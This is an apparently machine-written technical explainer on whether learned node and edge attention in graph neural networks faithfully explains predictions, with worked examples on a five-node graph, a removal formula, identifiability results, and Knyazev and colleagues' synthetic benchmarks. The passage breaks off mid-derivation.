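# Learned attention over graph nodes as an explanation, and its evaluation against known node importance

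## Attention over graph nodes, and what it would mean for it to explain a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Graphs can represent molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, as well as proteins, citation records and social networks. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. While making a prediction, some GNNs compute positive node weights that sum to one. Researchers call these weights attention, and many people read a high weight as a sign that the prediction depends on that node. Whether they are right depends on how the network uses the weights and on what it means for a prediction to depend on a node.

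### A five-node graph

In a small example graph, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, an edge joins node 3 to node 4, and another joins node 4 to node 5. Each node's features are three numbers that encode its colour, (1,0,0) for red, (0,1,0) for green or (0,0,1) for blue. The network's task is to count the green nodes. Two nodes are green in this graph, so the right answer is 2. *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) gives real networks this toy problem, which it calls Colors.

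| Node | Colour | Neighbours | Features | Vector after one round of summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | 2, 3 | (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
| 2 | red | 1, 3 | (1,0,0) | (1,1,1) |
| 3 | blue | 1, 2, 4 | (0,0,1) | (1,2,1) |
| 4 | green | 3, 5 | (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
| 5 | red | 4 | (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) |

The last column shows message passing, the operation at the core of most GNNs. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it a general form. In round $t$, node $i$ has a vector $h_i^{(t)}$. It adds up one message from each node $j$ in its set of neighbours $N(i)$ and uses the total to update its own vector:

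$$h_i^{(t+1)} = U_t\Big(h_i^{(t)},\; \sum_{j \in N(i)} M_t\big(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, b_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

Here $b_{ij}$ holds any features of the edge, and training determines the message function $M_t$ and the update function $U_t$. In the table, each message is simply the neighbour's vector, and the update adds the messages to the node's own vector. Node 5 is red, but after one round its vector also includes green from node 4. After two rounds it includes information from node 3, and after three rounds it includes information from every node. A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose features can reach its vector, and it grows by one step along the edges with each layer.

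To predict something about the whole graph, the network needs a readout, a step that combines all the node vectors into one vector regardless of their order. The simplest readout is a sum. Summing the raw features above gives (2,2,1), and the second entry is the answer.

### Weighting nodes, and deleting them

Node attention comes in before the readout. The network gives node $i$ a score, for instance the product $s_i = x_i \cdot p$ of its vector $x_i$ with a learned vector $p$. A softmax turns the scores into weights,

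$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and the network passes on $\alpha_i x_i$ in place of $x_i$. If $p$ is (0,3,0), the green nodes score 3 and the others 0, so nodes 1 and 4 get a weight of about 0.465 each and the other three about 0.023 each. Knyazev and colleagues also tried a separate small GNN as the source of the scores, which lets a node's surroundings affect its weight.

Older designs do not use a softmax. The model in *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks* (2015) multiplies each node's contribution to the readout by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from that node's final vector and input features. These gates are not normalized across nodes, so all of them can be close to 1, whereas softmax weights must sum to 1.

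Attention-based pooling deletes the low-weight nodes together with their edges. *Graph U-Nets* (Gao and Ji, 2019) ranks the nodes by their projection onto a learned vector, keeps the $k$ highest (hence "top-k pooling"), and multiplies each remaining node's features by a squashed version of its score. Without that multiplication, the learned vector would affect only the all-or-nothing choice of which nodes to keep, and gradient descent could not train it. *Self-Attention Graph Pooling* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2019) computes the score with a message-passing layer and keeps a fixed share of the nodes, a half or a quarter in its experiments.

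Keeping a fixed share of nodes is awkward when graphs have different numbers of green nodes. A share of 0.4 keeps exactly two of the five nodes, which suits this graph because two are green. If node 2 were green too, one green node would be dropped whatever the weights were. Knyazev and colleagues therefore kept every node whose weight exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 keeps both green nodes here and would keep three if there were three. But the same threshold can fail on larger graphs. If twenty green nodes split the attention evenly, each gets at most 0.05, and the threshold deletes the entire graph.

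Deleting a node also differs from giving it a weight of zero. Knyazev and colleagues point out that a node with all-zero features still takes part in the next layer, where the constant term can produce a nonzero message to its neighbours.

### Edge attention

Much of the literature on attention in graphs concerns a different quantity, a weight on each message. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) scores each pair of neighbours with a learned function, $e_{ij} = a(Wh_i, Wh_j)$, where $W$ is a learned matrix, and applies the softmax separately around each receiving node $i$. The weights on the messages into node $i$, including one from $i$ to itself, then sum to one. In the five-node graph, node 3 receives four messages and node 5 receives two, so a weight of 0.25 at node 3 and a weight of 0.5 at node 5 may both be no more than an even split. These networks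 (GATs) often run several attention mechanisms, or heads, side by side in every layer, so a single edge has many weights.

Getting node scores from a GAT requires choosing a way to convert its edge weights. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, average each edge's weights over layers and heads, then give half of the result to the node at each end. This favours well-connected nodes. Even if every node in the small graph weights all its incoming messages equally, node 3 gets 0.875 and node 5 gets 0.42, counting both directions of each edge and leaving out messages from a node to itself. *MEGAN* (2022) instead sums the raw attention scores over the layers and pools the resulting edge scores onto nearby nodes.

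Averaging attention weights over layers also loses information. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, give the example of an edge with a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, whose message then passes through a connection with a weight of 0.25 in the second. The message is scaled by the product of the two weights, 0.225, which cannot be inferred from their average, 0.575.

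### Why the weights look like explanations

Attention weights are a convenient explanation because they already exist once the network has made its prediction, whereas other attribution methods (procedures that score each node or edge for its part in a prediction) need gradients, extra training or many further runs of the network. The terms used to describe attention also encourage people to read it as an explanation. Veličković and colleagues introduced their scores as indicating the "importance" of one node's features to another and hoped that the weights would make the network easier to interpret. *SpaPool* (2025) still describes pooling scores as importance scores, and a survey, *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026), describes attention as focusing on the nodes that are important to the task. These descriptions express what the designers intended, but the usual training loss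 measures only the prediction, so a network can do well on it with weights that don't reflect importance.

Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023) set out to test attention weights because other researchers had questioned their fidelity, and reported the work in *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) also treats the weights' fidelity as contested, drawing largely on an older dispute about attention in language models.

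Pooling seems to offer something firmer than vocabulary, since a node that the network has deleted looks unable to matter. Knyazev and colleagues make this argument for pooling at the input layer, where, they write, the network decides "only based on pooled nodes". At the input layer it very nearly works. (A deleted node has still counted in the softmax's denominator, so it has altered the survivors' weights a little.)

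It fails deeper in the network, as the five-node graph shows. After one round of summing, node 3 has the vector (1,2,1). A network that scores nodes by their green entry, the second, and keeps only the best one will keep node 3, which is blue, and delete both green nodes. Leaving aside the scaling by the attention weight, it can then read the correct answer, 2, from node 3's green entry. If we blank node 1 by setting its colour to (0,0,0) and leaving its edges alone, the answer drops to 1, even though the network deleted node 1.

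Real architectures have this structure. Gao and Ji put a message-passing layer before every pooling layer, and the method in *Structure-Feature based Graph Self-adaptive Pooling* (2020) deliberately merges neighbours' features into the nodes it keeps before discarding the rest. Knyazev and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that in deeper layers a node's weight represents a whole neighbourhood, which makes it harder to interpret.

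### Right about the task or right about the network

Suppose the weights are largest on nodes 1 and 4. We can check them against the task, whose rule, "count the green nodes", makes nodes 1 and 4 important and the others unimportant, whatever any particular network does. Importance labels are scores that follow from the task's rule in this way, and label agreement is how well an explanation matches them. We can also check the weights against the network by changing each node in turn and observing the output. The network's reliance on a node is how much its output depends on that node, under a stated way of changing or removing it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that its scores match reliance.

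This distinction predates its use on graphs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task, since such an argument has nothing to do with how the model decides. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and observes that either can occur without the other. Plausibility is not quite the same as label agreement, because people can find a wrong explanation convincing, but both differ from faithfulness in the same way.

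The graph literature uses these terms inconsistently. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use "attribution accuracy" to mean label agreement. They use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than the one used here, measuring whether an attribution method's accuracy falls along with the network's performance when they deliberately damage the training data. They also state the assumption that links the two questions, that an attribution should highlight the labelled nodes if the model is "right for the right reasons".

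That condition can easily fail. If every training graph contains as many red nodes as green ones, as the five-node graph does, a network can count the red nodes instead and make no mistakes in training. The table below lists four networks that all answer 2. To test whether a network relies on a node, we blank the node's colour and leave its edges in place.

| | Output relies on the attended nodes | Output does not rely on the attended nodes |
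|---|---|---|
| Attention on the task-relevant (green) nodes | The network keeps nodes 1 and 4 and counts them. The weights agree with the labels and are faithful. | The network puts high weights on nodes 1 and 4 in one branch, but its last layer uses only a count of red nodes from a second, unweighted branch. The weights agree with the labels and are unfaithful. |
| Attention on other nodes | The network keeps nodes 2 and 5 and counts them. The weights disagree with the labels and are faithful. | The network passes messages first, keeps node 3 and reads the green count from its vector. The weights disagree with the labels and are unfaithful. |

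Knyazev and colleagues came close to the ideal case when they trained the attention directly to match the labels. On Colors, one of their networks with threshold pooling scored 99.8 out of 100 for ranking green nodes above the others. It counted correctly on every test graph of the size used in training, and on about 89% of larger graphs with unfamiliar colours. They did not measure reliance in this network, but it computed attention from the node colours and pooling removed the low-weight nodes, so the output could depend on little except the remaining nodes.

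The network that counts red nodes also has a real counterpart. When Knyazev and colleagues trained the attention only through the prediction loss, some runs started from a poor initial vector and never recovered, so the network kept pooling the wrong nodes and counted badly. Somebody grading those weights against the labels would record a failed explanation, but the weights probably showed fairly accurately which nodes the network was using, and the network itself was at fault. Such weights are valuable because they can expose spurious correlations, which Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues list among the uses of attribution. In the red-and-green example, the training accuracy would be perfect, so the weights might be the only sign of a problem.

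A network that puts attention on the right nodes but ignores them when making its prediction is dangerous, because its attention gets a perfect score when compared with the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. The two-branch network in the table is a constructed example, and Knyazev and colleagues report no measured one. They could hardly have found one, since they computed the effect of removing nodes only for networks without attention.

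The network that keeps node 3 is an odder case because it counts green nodes by a sound method. Its weights mislead only a reader who takes them to be about node 3's own colour. How the network is judged also depends on the test. Blanking node 3 leaves the output at 2. Deleting node 3 and its edges leaves no node with more than one green node in its receptive field, so the output falls to 1, as it does when node 1 or node 4 is deleted. By this second test, the network relies on node 3, which is blue, as much as on either green node.

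## When a softmax weight can match a node's effect on the output

A network can use its attention weights directly, with no second branch and no message passing, and still rely on its nodes in a different order from the one the weights suggest. The simplest readout in which this happens is a weighted average,

$$y = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $a_i$ is node $i$'s softmax weight and $v_i$ is its value, meaning its contribution to the output before weighting. If the last layer multiplies the readout vector by a learned vector $w$, for example, then $v_i = w \cdot x_i$.

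### Removing one node

The derivation and worked examples here are original rather than taken from a paper, although researchers on language models have proved the same formula for another purpose. When node $i$ leaves the graph, its term leaves the softmax's denominator, and each remaining weight $a_j$ grows to $a_j/(1-a_i)$. The output without node $i$ is therefore

$$y_{-i} = \frac{y - a_i v_i}{1-a_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y - y_{-i} = \frac{a_i\,(v_i - y)}{1-a_i}.$$

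Suppose two nodes have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.1 and 2.0. The output is 0.48.

| Node | Weight | Value | Weighted contribution | Output without the node | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

Attention and removal both rank node 1 first, while contribution ranks node 2 first. Node 1 adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, but its share of the weight keeps the output low. Removing it shifts all the weight to node 2 and raises the output to 2.0.

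The weighted contribution $a_i v_i$ also measures how much the output changes, but when we delete that product from the sum and leave the other weights alone. This lowers the output by 0.08 for node 1 and by 0.40 for node 2. So even in this tiny network, which node matters more depends on whether the remaining weights adjust.

The example is kinder to attention than most graphs would be. Since $y$ is an average of node $i$'s value and the output without node $i$, with weights $a_i$ and $1-a_i$, the removal formula has a second form:

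$$y - y_{-i} = a_i\,(v_i - y_{-i}).$$

Removing a node changes the output by the node's weight times the difference between its value and the average of the others. With two nodes, the size of this difference is the same for both, so the effects are always proportional to the weights. Knyazev and colleagues' leave-one-out score divides each node's change by the sum of all the changes, so nodes with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 get scores of exactly 0.8 and 0.2.

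Three nodes are enough to break this. In the next example the output is 1.0.

| Node | Weight | Value | Weighted contribution | Output without the node | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Node 1 has most of the attention and supplies most of the output, but removing it doesn't change the output because the other two nodes also average 1.0. From highest to lowest, the nodes rank 1, 2, 3 by attention; 1, 3, 2 by contribution; and 2, 3, 1 by the effect of removal.

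The three rankings agree when, for every pair of nodes with $a_i > a_j$, both

$$a_i|v_i| > a_j|v_j| \quad\text{and}\quad a_i|v_i - y_{-i}| > a_j|v_j - y_{-j}|.$$

A node with twice the weight of another ranks above it unless the other node's value, or gap, is at least twice as large. An easy case is a graph with one relevant node, where that node has more than half the weight and every other node has a value of zero. Ranking by removal then gives the same order as ranking by attention. Ranking by contribution also puts the relevant node first, with the rest tied at zero.

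A second relevant node weakens the match between weight and effect, because each relevant node makes the other nearly redundant. In the five-node graph, suppose the two green nodes each have a weight of 0.465 and a value of 1, while the others each have a weight of 0.023 and a value of 0. The output is 0.93. Removing a green node changes it by 0.060, and removing any other node changes it by 0.022. The weights rank the nodes correctly, but a green node has twenty times the weight of any other node and less than three times the effect. Sharper attention makes this mismatch worse, since the ratio of the weights grows without limit while the ratio of the effects never reaches 3.

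### The same formula in language models

A language model with attention stores vectors for the tokens (words or pieces of words) it has already read, and engineers save memory by discarding some of these vectors, usually those of the tokens with the least attention. In *CAOTE*, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) proved that the change in the attention output from discarding one token is the first formula above, with vectors in place of numbers, and they used the size of that change to decide which tokens to discard. When they added this term to three methods that rank tokens by attention, performance improved overall on a set of long-document tasks, by more than 30% for one method. This is practical evidence that the values carry information about a token's effect that the weights lack, although it comes from networks with many layers and no graph.

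*DropKV* (2026) extends the result to the removal of several items at once. For a set $J$ with total weight $P$, the change is

$$y - y_{-J} = \frac{1}{1-P}\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(v_i - y).$$

The two green nodes in the five-node graph are redundant. Removing either one changes the output by 0.060, but removing both lowers it from 0.93 to zero. Testing nodes one at a time would therefore miss most of the network's reliance on the pair.

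Low weights are more informative than high ones in this setting. If no value is larger than $C$ in size, the second form of the removal formula limits the change to $2Ca_i$. *ForesightKV* (2026) proves a similar bound, proportional to the discarded weight, for language models. A node with almost no weight therefore has almost no effect, but a node with a large weight may have a large effect or none. The bound applies to the absolute size of the change, so if the values largely cancel and the output is small, a small change can still be a large fraction of the output. *MomentKV* (2026) splits the error into the lost attention and the difference between the discarded and retained content, as the second form does. In a model with eight billion parameters, it found an average relative error of over 20%, mainly because the discarded content was nearly perpendicular to the rest.

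### What normalisation does to the weights

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. In a graph of five nodes with no green ones, the colour-scoring network from the earlier example gives every node a score of 0, so each gets a weight of 0.2 although none matters. Other normalising functions can produce exact zeros. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) proposes learning a sparsity parameter for each edge.

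The weights also depend on the number of nodes in the graph. If the same scores, 3 for green and 0 for other colours, apply to a graph with two green nodes and 198 others, each green node gets 0.084 instead of 0.465, and the green share of total attention falls from 93% to 17%. Knyazev and colleagues trained on graphs of at most 25 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 200, so changes of this size can arise in their setting. They found that the best pooling thresholds were usually near $1/N$, the weight each of $N$ nodes would get from an even split.

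Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Scores of 3 and 0 produce the same weights as scores of 103 and 100, so a high weight shows only that a node scored higher than the other nodes in the same softmax. *Attention Graphons* (2026), a theoretical study of attention patterns in graph transformers, instead uses the scores before the softmax, from which the weights can still be recovered.

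Because the weights sum to one, a plain weighted average also loses counts. Perfect attention on Colors gives each green node an equal share and the others nothing, so the average of the features is (0,1,0) whether the graph has one green node or twenty. A network with only this readout could not do the task. Knyazev and colleagues' networks apply further layers to the pooled nodes and then take an unweighted sum, in which each remaining node can add a constant amount. Edge attention has the same weakness, since a node receives the same average from one green neighbour as from five. *Attention-based graph neural networks* cites a remedy by Zhang and Xie, who changed the attention mechanism to preserve the number of neighbours.

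### What a weight refers to after message passing

The removal formula assumes that removing a node leaves the other nodes' scores and values unchanged. This isn't true after message passing, because removing a node changes its neighbours' vectors, which determine their scores and values. Even with the scores held fixed, a node's weight also applies to the neighbours' features contained in its vector, as in the earlier network that kept only node 3.

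After one round of summing on the five-node graph, the vectors of nodes 1, 2 and 3 all contain node 1's features. If the readout gives node 3 a weight of 0.6 and the other nodes 0.1 each, node 1's features enter the readout with a total weight of 0.8.

| Node | Attention weight | Vectors that include its features | Total weight on its features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 |
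| 3 | 0.6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4, 5 | 0.2 |

Node 3 has six times the attention of node 1, but its features count for only slightly more. Nodes 4 and 5 have equal attention, but node 4's features count four times as much as node 5's. If the message-passing layers also use attention, the weights multiply along each path as well, as in Shin and colleagues' example.

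These totals are exact only because the layer just adds. With nonlinear layers, researchers have to estimate the mixing. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, did this for BERT, a twelve-layer language model, by measuring how sensitive each token's vector was to each input token. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor for 30% of the vectors. A linear map could still identify the original token from its final vector 93% of the time, so a vector can identify its node even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Mixing may be much milder in a shallow GNN on a sparse graph, because BERT's attention lets every token reach every other in a single layer.

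*Concept Graph Convolutions* examines a synthetic dataset where a small house-shaped pattern is attached to a larger graph. The house node that joined the pattern to the rest of the graph had an attention score of only 0.45. The paper attributes this to the node's vector including information from outside the house, whereas the corresponding node on the other side represents the pattern more cleanly. The lower weight may therefore be a reasonable response to what the vector contains, even though it would look like an error when scored against labels that mark the whole house.

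### Different weights with the same output

Three nodes with values 0, 1 and 2 give an output of 1 if their weights are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The output is still 1 if the weights are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, even though the middle node's weight has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1.

Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the output of the attention step determines them uniquely. They proved that weights are generally not identifiable when the number of items exceeds the dimension of the value vectors by more than one. There are then more free weights than equations, so infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to one give the same output. Knyazev and colleagues used hidden vectors of 64 numbers on Colors, so weights over such vectors would generally not be identifiable in graphs of 66 nodes or more. For edge attention, the items are the neighbours that send messages to a node.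 Many nodes have too few neighbours for the proof to apply, but some graphs are dense, such as those in one protein dataset, where nodes have 597 neighbours on average.

Weights can reflect a node's effect on the output even when the output does not determine the weights. The two sets of weights in the example give the same output on the intact graph, but removing either outer node changes the output by 0.05 with the first set and by 0.82 with the second. The outer nodes' weights reflect this difference in both cases. The middle node has no effect in either network because its value equals the output, so its weight of 0.9 is misleading for the reason given earlier. Non-uniqueness shows that nobody can work backwards from one output to the weights. It does not show whether the actual weights match the actual network's reliance on each node, which experiments that swap the weights of trained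 networks address more directly.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the original proof. Alternative weights must produce the same output, but the network's scoring step must also be able to generate them. In the five-node graph, the two green nodes, 1 and 4, have identical features. Moving attention from node 4 to node 1 would therefore leave the average unchanged, but a score computed from those features always gives the two nodes equal weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that the size of the vectors used for scoring limits which alternatives are possible. They concluded that attention is more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, though still not unique in general. They also proposed transformer layers with more identifiable weights, which performed about as well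 on ten text-classification datasets.

In the simplest node attention, node $i$ has score $x_i \cdot p$ and the readout is the weighted average of the same vectors $x_i$. Two scoring vectors $p$ and $q$ that give the same readout then also give the same weights. As the scoring vector moves in a straight line from $p$ to $q$, the weighted average of $(q-p)\cdot x_i$ changes at a rate equal to the weighted variance of $(q-p)\cdot x_i$. This variance is positive unless $(q-p)\cdot x_i$ is the same for every node, in which case all the scores shift by the same amount and the weights don't change. Otherwise the average increases along the whole path, so the readouts at $p$ and $q$ differ. However, a later layer that reduces the readout to one number can map different readouts to the same prediction, so the prediction may not determine the weights.

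Brunner and colleagues' remedy was "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the attention output. In BERT, this removed a peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers. But Brunner and colleagues acknowledged that effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that this makes them hard to interpret. Effective weights can also misrepresent the effect of removing a node. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). Because effective attention ignores how the remaining weights would adjust, it gives the first node zero even though removing that node changes the output by 0.82 in one of the two networks.

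### One ranking for every receiving node

One would expect different nodes in a GAT to be able to rank the same neighbours differently. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a single head of the original GAT cannot do this. Its score for a message from node $j$ to node $i$ is

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\big) = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j\big).$$

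The bars join two vectors end to end, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of the learned vector $a$. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones by a constant factor. For a given receiver $i$, the first term, $a_1^\top W h_i$, is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the neighbours' ranking depends only on $a_2^\top W h_j$, which doesn't involve the receiver. The receiver can therefore affect how even the weights are, but not their order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

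In the five-node graph, nodes 1 and 2 both receive messages from nodes 1, 2 and 3 (counting each node's message to itself). Suppose a task requires every node to give the most weight to messages from its own colour. Node 1 should then rank green first, and node 2 red. But in a one-head GAT, whichever colour scores higher comes first at both nodes.

GATv2, Brody and colleagues' revised network, changes the order of operations:

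$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \text{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big).$$

In the original, $W$ and $a$ are applied one after the other, so they amount to a single linear step. GATv2 puts the nonlinearity between them, which lets the sender's and receiver's features interact. For example, one hidden unit can compute the difference between two features and another its negative. If LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, the two units' outputs sum to 0.8 times the absolute difference. With negative output weights, the score is highest when the features match. Applied to the three colour features, this gives nodes 1 and 2 a weight of about 0.71 each on their own colour. *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (2026) bases its theory on a score of this form and analyses how the attention becomes unreliable when noise affects all the features or corrupts some of them.

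Brody and colleagues compared GAT and GATv2 on a lookup task. Each graph has $k$ key nodes, each with a letter and a number, and $k$ query nodes with only a letter. An edge joins every query to every key, and the network must give each query the number paired with its letter. The pairings change from graph to graph. A one-head GAT could not fit even the training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 scored 100% on both with a single head, even with 100 keys. It also lost less accuracy than GAT when Brody and colleagues added random false edges to two real datasets. On some benchmarks, though, networks without attention did better than both.

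The proof applies to each head separately. Two heads can have different rankings, and a receiver can make one head's weights sharper than the other's, so the average over heads may rank neighbours differently at different nodes. Brody and colleagues consider the original GAT sufficient when a task has one global ranking of influential nodes, which may have been true of the citation datasets for which Veličković and colleagues designed it. When importance depends on the receiver, the weights of a one-head GAT cannot agree with the labels at every node, however long it trains. The weights may still describe how much the network relies on each neighbour, since the network uses them to combine its messages and the removal formula applies to each of those weighted averages.

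## How synthetic tasks supply importance labels and scores

To check attention weights, researchers need to know which nodes matter for the task, and real datasets rarely include this information. Knyazev and colleagues therefore generated graphs for two counting problems where the rules determine which nodes matter, and added a third task based on images of handwritten digits. They "heuristically define" each node's importance in solving the task correctly.

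### The three tasks and their labels

The Colors task is to count the green nodes in a graph, as in the earlier examples. If a graph has $N_{green}$ green nodes, each gets an importance label of $1/N_{green}$ and every other node gets zero. In the five-node graph, nodes 1 and 4 are green, so each gets 0.5. The edges don't affect the count, and a node's colour alone determines whether it matters.

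The Triangles task is to count the triangles in a graph. If $T_i$ is the number of triangles that include node $i$, the node's importance label is $T_i/\sum_j T_j$. The five-node graph has one triangle, so nodes 1, 2 and 3 get a third each and the other two get zero. Adding an edge between nodes 2 and 4 creates a second triangle. Nodes 2 and 3 then belong to two triangles, and nodes 1 and 4 to one. The labels become 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, so they are graded, unlike the Colors labels.

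The number of triangles in a graph is $\text{trace}(A^3)/6$, where $A$ is a matrix with a 1 for every pair of joined nodes. The trace of $A^3$ counts the three-step walks that end where they began, and each triangle produces six of them (three starting points, two directions). The task was still hard for GNNs, so Knyazev and colleagues gave every node its degree (its number of neighbours) as an input feature. Degree helps, but it doesn't determine whether a node is in a triangle. In the original five-node graph, nodes 1, 2 and 4 all have two neighbours, but node 4 is in no triangle. A node's score has to depend on how its neighbours are connected, and for this task Knyazev and colleagues computed the scores with a separate GNN.

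The third task, MNIST-75sp, comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. An algorithm groups each image's pixels into at most 75 patches, called superpixels. Each superpixel becomes a node whose features are its brightness and the coordinates of its centre, and the edges depend on the distances between centres. The network has to identify the digit. The superpixels with nonzero brightness share the importance equally, on the reasoning that only they determine the digit.

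This last rule is the loosest of the three. In their earlier workshop paper, *Understanding Attention in Graph Neural Networks*, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer made each of an image's 784 pixels a node and labelled the nonzero ones in the same way, though they acknowledged that more sophisticated strategies were possible. When training attention towards a target in the later paper, they found it useful to set the label to zero for any superpixel with a brightness below 0.5. This change makes a faint patch at the edge of a pen stroke unimportant, although the basic definition counts it as important.

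The labels for Colors and Triangles, though defined "heuristically", exactly match the leave-one-out scores of a network that always counts correctly. In Colors, deleting a green node lowers the network's count by one and deleting any other node changes nothing, so the scores are $1/N_{green}$ for green nodes and zero for the rest. In Triangles, deleting node $i$ destroys $T_i$ triangles, so its score is $T_i/\sum_j T_j$. For a perfect counter, attention weights that match the labels therefore also match the network's reliance on each node, if reliance means the effect of deletion. This is not guaranteed for a network that makes mistakes or succeeds only on familiar graphs. It is not guaranteed on MNIST-75sp either, because a good classifier can usually recognise a digit with one patch missing, and dark patches also carry information (a gap on the left distinguishes a 3 from an 8).

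### Larger graphs, new colours and noise

| Task | Training graphs | Ordinary test graphs | Harder test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 500, with 4 to 25 nodes | 2,500 of the same kind | 2,500 with up to 200 nodes; 2,500 more that also have unseen colours |
| Triangles | 30,000, with 4 to 25 nodes | 5,000 of the same kind | 5,000 with up to 100 nodes |
| MNIST-75sp | 60,000, with up to 75 nodes | 10,000 of the same kind | 10,000 with noisy brightness; 10,000 with noise in three colour channels |

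Knyazev and colleagues added the harder sets because they regard generalization as one of attention's main strengths. A network that discards what doesn't matter can reduce an unfamiliar graph to something like the graphs it saw in training. Colors is designed to reward this. Its graphs never contain more than ten green nodes, so a good attention mechanism should remove almost all of a 200-node graph, leaving no more nodes than a training graph has. The noisy images follow a practice from image recognition, where small corruptions can make a network misclassify a picture that people still recognize.

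The unseen colours also distinguish scoring rules that look identical during training. Graphs with these colours use a fourth channel, transparency, which is always zero in the training graphs. Green is still (0,1,0,0). Every other node has a zero in the green channel and any combination of zeros and ones in the other three, giving eight possible non-green colours instead of two.

Suppose one network scores nodes with the vector (0,3,0,0) and another with (−3,0,−3,0). On the training colours, the first gives green nodes 3 and the others 0, while the second gives green nodes 0 and the others −3. The two sets of scores differ by a constant, so the softmax weights are the same on graphs of any size. A node with zeros in all four channels scores 0 in both networks. This is well below green in the first network but equal to green in the second, so the second network gives the node as much attention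 as each green node it is meant to count. The second network learned to give red and blue nodes low scores, which in training had the same effect as giving green nodes high scores.

Knyazev and colleagues made the first set of noisy images by adding normally distributed noise to each superpixel's brightness, leaving its shape and position unchanged. For the second set, they added two colour channels and applied stronger, independent noise to all three channels. Noise makes nearly every superpixel's brightness nonzero, so the importance labels only make sense if they come from the clean image.

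Prediction accuracy is available for each of these test sets separately, but Knyazev and colleagues computed their attention score on all of a task's test sets combined. The score could therefore be high even if attention was poor on one test set, and it can't be matched to the accuracy on a single set, such as the recoloured graphs.

### Scoring one graph

The attention AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important node has more attention than a randomly chosen unimportant one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a network gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to the nodes of a new graph, coloured green, red, green, blue and red respectively. The two green nodes are the important ones, and they form six pairs with the other three. The first green node, at 0.40, has more attention than all three. The second, at 0.15, has more than the blue node and the last red node but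 less than the red node at 0.30. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Papers often multiply it by 100.

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of important nodes that a threshold keeps against the share of unimportant nodes it keeps, for every possible threshold. In this graph, a threshold of 0.35 keeps one green node and nothing else, while a threshold of 0.12 keeps both green nodes and one red. Knyazev and colleagues wanted to choose pooling thresholds by balancing missed important nodes against unimportant ones kept, and gave this as a reason for preferring AUC to a rank correlation.

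AUC grades the weights after training. To train the weights towards the labels, Knyazev and colleagues added a second term to the loss, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

$$L = L_{task} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \alpha_i^{GT}\,\log\frac{\alpha_i^{GT}}{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $L_{task}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $\alpha_i^{GT}$ is node $i$'s label, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, $N$ is the number of nodes, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the labels count. In the example, the two green nodes have labels of 0.5, so the sum is

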